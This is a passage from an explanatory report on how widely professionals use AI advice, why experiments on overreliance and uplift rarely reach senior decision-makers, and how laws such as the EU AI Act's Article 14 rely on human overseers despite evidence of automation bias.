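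Employees may use AI that their employer hasn't adopted, which helps explain why surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of employers. Bick and colleagues call even their worker survey figures a lower bound, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software. For example, a radiologist might say she doesn't use AI because she doesn't know that it chooses the order of her scans.

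Adoption has been fast on most of these measures. It rose from 38% to 81% among physicians between 2023 and 2026, and from 8.7% to 20.2% among firms in the OECD data between 2023 and 2025.

Figures for governments and armed forces are less useful. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. One of these uses might be a translation tool and another a system that screens benefit claims. The claim that 20 soldiers with Maven did the work of 2,000 is about labour saved in one unit, not how many officers rely on AI advice.

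### Using AI at work and using it to decide

The 81% includes both physicians who have AI write up their notes and those who ask it for a diagnosis. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that in the same survey 39% of physicians used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, 28% to document visits or billing, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The diagnosis figure comes closest to measuring advice on a decision, and it is about a fifth of the overall figure.

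Businesses show a similar pattern. Bonney and colleagues found that 45% of businesses that had adopted AI, or about 8% of all businesses, used it for strategy and business development. That use could range from choosing which market to enter to polishing a presentation. Workers' most common uses of generative AI were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

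Few surveys ask about decisions directly. Gallup's late-2025 list of AI uses, reproduced by The Decoder, includes consolidating information (42% of users) and forecasting (9%) but has no item for making or checking a decision. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts "assisting in decision making" in the same category as automating workflows, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, so readers can't separate the two. The SAS survey described earlier asked whether agents played some part in decisions, but that could cover almost any involvement.

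These figures suggest that people are adopting AI more slowly for consequential decisions than for office work in general. But helping with work and helping to decide overlap. The analysts who studied the farming cooperative used an agent to write code, and using it changed most of their choices. An executive who asks AI to summarize a report may never see the paragraph that would have changed her mind, yet in a survey she would probably say that she used AI to consolidate information.

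Users may not report such effects reliably either. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), most frequent users say that AI has not changed how much mental effort they put in. Some of them may be right, but the farm analysts rarely mentioned the agent's influence, so survey answers are weak evidence on this point.

### In what sense the research is thin

Experiments since the 1990s have found that students, pilots, pathologists and physicians sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice when they could have checked it. Two meta-analyses of average performance reached similar results despite having almost no studies in common. Another experiment of this kind with online workers would therefore add little.

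The claim holds for questions on which the existing studies disagree. Deadlines made people follow more advice in some experiments and seemed to make them worse at judging it in others. Over time, judges in Virginia relied less on risk scores, while radiologists rejected fewer AI flags for blood clots. Because the results differ in this way, researchers would have to test whether a finding carries over to a general or a minister in a crisis. None of the main studies compared earlier included people at that level.

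The gap between adoption and evidence is clearest for executives. Bick and colleagues found that 79.7% of chief executives used generative AI for work, one of the highest rates of any occupation. Yet research on executives consists mostly of surveys about their attitudes.

There is a lot of research, but it is badly matched to the most consequential uses of AI. The extent of the mismatch is uncertain because the surveys show little about how often people in senior positions use AI to make decisions.

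### Models change faster than trials finish

Three of the studies described earlier (the Kenyan trial, the LSAT experiment and the reasoning puzzles) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Two of them appeared in 2026, after several generations of newer models had replaced it.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about this and other problems. All had run, or were running, human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Six of the 16 studies they discussed concerned biology or biological risk, and others covered areas such as medicine, software and cybersecurity. The practitioners were mostly American academics and independent researchers, and only one worked for an AI company.

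A model can change during a study. One practitioner planning a cybersecurity study said that a public model had begun refusing far more requests and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at the same time, researchers can still measure the effect of access to a changing product. But if some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the results average over two different systems, perhaps without the researchers knowing.

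The comparison group changes too. People assigned to work without AI may now have it in their search engine or word processor, and some will secretly use a chatbot. Suppose access to AI raises scores by 10 points, but 40% of the comparison group uses it anyway and benefits just as much. The comparison group's average then rises by 4 points, so the measured gain is only 6.

Participants also get better at using AI. One practitioner said that a complete novice might gain little from a model today but succeed with it after six months of learning. This makes uplift studies hard to update. A developer can rerun a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) on a new model in hours, but a research team has to recruit new participants, who may have more experience with AI than the first group.

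The practitioners suggested several remedies. AI companies could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model until a study ends. Researchers could lend the comparison group laptops that block AI sites, or tell participants afterwards that they can admit to having used AI and still be paid. Shared sets of tasks would save each team from designing its own, and a clear description of what the comparison group was allowed to use would make results easier to compare.

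One practitioner also pointed out that companies often introduce a product in stages. If a hospital group gives a system to half its clinics in March and the rest in September, researchers can compare the two halves between those dates, at little cost and with the staff who will use it. This works only if the order has nothing to do with which clinics would benefit most. If the most enthusiastic clinics go first, the comparison will overstate the system's benefit.

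Experiments on reliance can avoid part of the problem by storing the advice in advance, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in their film quiz. Every participant sees the same answers, whatever happens to the model. But participants cannot ask follow-up questions, and the advice still comes from a model that will soon be outdated.

A study's use of an older AI model matters more for some findings than for others. People's tendency to skip checking has persisted through several generations of technology. Findings on whether a person improves on the AI's accuracy are much less stable, because they depend on how accurate the AI is. Rapid changes in models explain why some results are out of date, but not why researchers have tested so few senior people, since officers and executives were no easier to recruit when software changed slowly.

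### Experts are expensive and online workers are cheap

Bick and colleagues paid a survey company $5.50 per completed response, so 300 responses would cost $1,650. Paying 300 lawyers for half an hour each, at $300 an hour, would cost $45,000, and many would still decline. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because the budget did not cover practising lawyers.

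Research on senior decision-makers may be limited less by money than by how few of them there are and how little time they have. A country has only a few dozen people who might advise its leader on a nuclear launch, and they cannot spend a day in a laboratory whenever a new model comes out. Even in larger professions, studies tend to be small. One included 28 pathology professionals, and another included 44 physicians.

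The scarcity of senior people only partly excuses the lack of experiments on them. Lushenko's survey and the Charter survey both reached senior people, so a short experiment with some of them should be possible too. A cheap sample of online workers is sensible for a first test of an idea, but it is a problem when researchers stop there. They have little reason to go on if a journal accepts those results.

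### Closed systems and errors nobody may plant

Outsiders cannot study a system without access to it. The Israeli experiments had to use a replica of a targeting system, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab. Companies also withhold results. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial secrecy.

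Published results can omit too much to be useful. One practitioner complained that the reports AI companies issue with new models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for a task. The interviewees proposed sharing sensitive details with a limited group of vetted readers, and one said that researchers can negotiate the right to publish before a study begins. Negotiating that right is easier for a team that does not depend on the company for access to its model.

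Opening the records would solve only part of the problem. The hospitals in the blood-clot study shared theirs, but researchers cannot recover a radiologist's first opinion if nobody wrote it down.

The best way to measure how often emergency doctors follow wrong advice would be to insert errors at random into the advice they get about real patients. This would be unethical, because some patients would get the wrong treatment as a result of the study. Researchers can instead plant errors in simulations, as in Pakistan, or use scans of past patients, but in both cases the participants know that their mistakes can't harm anyone.

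When researchers do not yet know whether advice helps, they can ethically randomize who receives it in the care of real patients, as in the Kenyan trial. Such a trial can show whether a system improves care overall, but it includes only the errors the system happens to make. If the system makes few errors, researchers have few chances to observe overreliance.

Lack of funding could be another cause, but there is little evidence for it. Paskov and colleagues argue that public bodies and philanthropists are best placed to pay for work that no single organisation has a reason to fund, and they describe research teams reinventing one another's methods. But they give no spending figures, and without a comparison of what funders spend on this research and on other AI research, nobody can say how far extra funding would reduce the lag.

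### Laws that rely on human overseers

Legislators have set rules for human oversight of AI before the missing studies have been done. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

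These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the requirements that the European Commission proposed to postpone. The final amendments took effect in July 2026. Rules for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028.

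Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias without specifying how often an overseer must catch a mistake. Several experiments suggest that awareness is not enough. Pilots shut down an engine after a false warning even though they knew better, and wrong advice still seems to have misled the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to evaluate AI output. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with a training course that doesn't change anyone's decisions.

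The right to override a system also has limits. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves an AI's shortlist. Like an officer with an AI-generated list of targets, she never sees what the system left out. Bader urges companies to record what a system ranked, filtered or left out, and to learn from overrides. His opinion piece does not test these ideas, but such records would give researchers much of the data they now lack.

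The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main international text on those systems is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding, but it says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The military experiments described earlier did not compare soldiers who had this training with soldiers who had not, so they cannot show what kind of training would work.

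In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), was that AI should remain "always under human control". Neither account defines involvement or control, so an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man would count as involved in the decision.

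### Whether weak oversight is better than none

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests people do badly. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When the system fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved its output instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

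Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security in armed forces. Sometimes the person makes things worse. When a US Navy F/A-18 is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, the pilots watch but keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Kahn is more hopeful than Green about what institutions can do, because armed forces can test systems, write procedures and train users more thoroughly than most employers can.

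The obvious reply to Green is that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than no reviewer. If a benefits system wrongly refuses 100 people a year, and reviewers catch 30 of these mistakes without introducing new ones, those 30 people benefit from the oversight even though it is imperfect.

Green's objection instead compares the results under an oversight rule with what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose the agency's caseworkers used to refuse 50 people wrongly each year, and it would never have bought the system without the promise of human review. If it now wrongly refuses 70, the rule meant to protect claimants has left 20 more of them without money. Experiments on reliance can measure how reviewers behave, which also affects whether oversight helps, but they cannot show whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. Green bases his case that they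 do on his reading of the policies, not on a comparison of agencies with and without them.

The reply also depends on reviewers not adding many errors of their own. A reviewer who often overrules correct advice can cancel the benefit of catching mistakes. In one American city, most of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and reject it. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Few agencies today could produce the evidence he asks for. Requiring it would give them a reason to pay for studies and open their systems to researchers, but it could also delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers they would assist.
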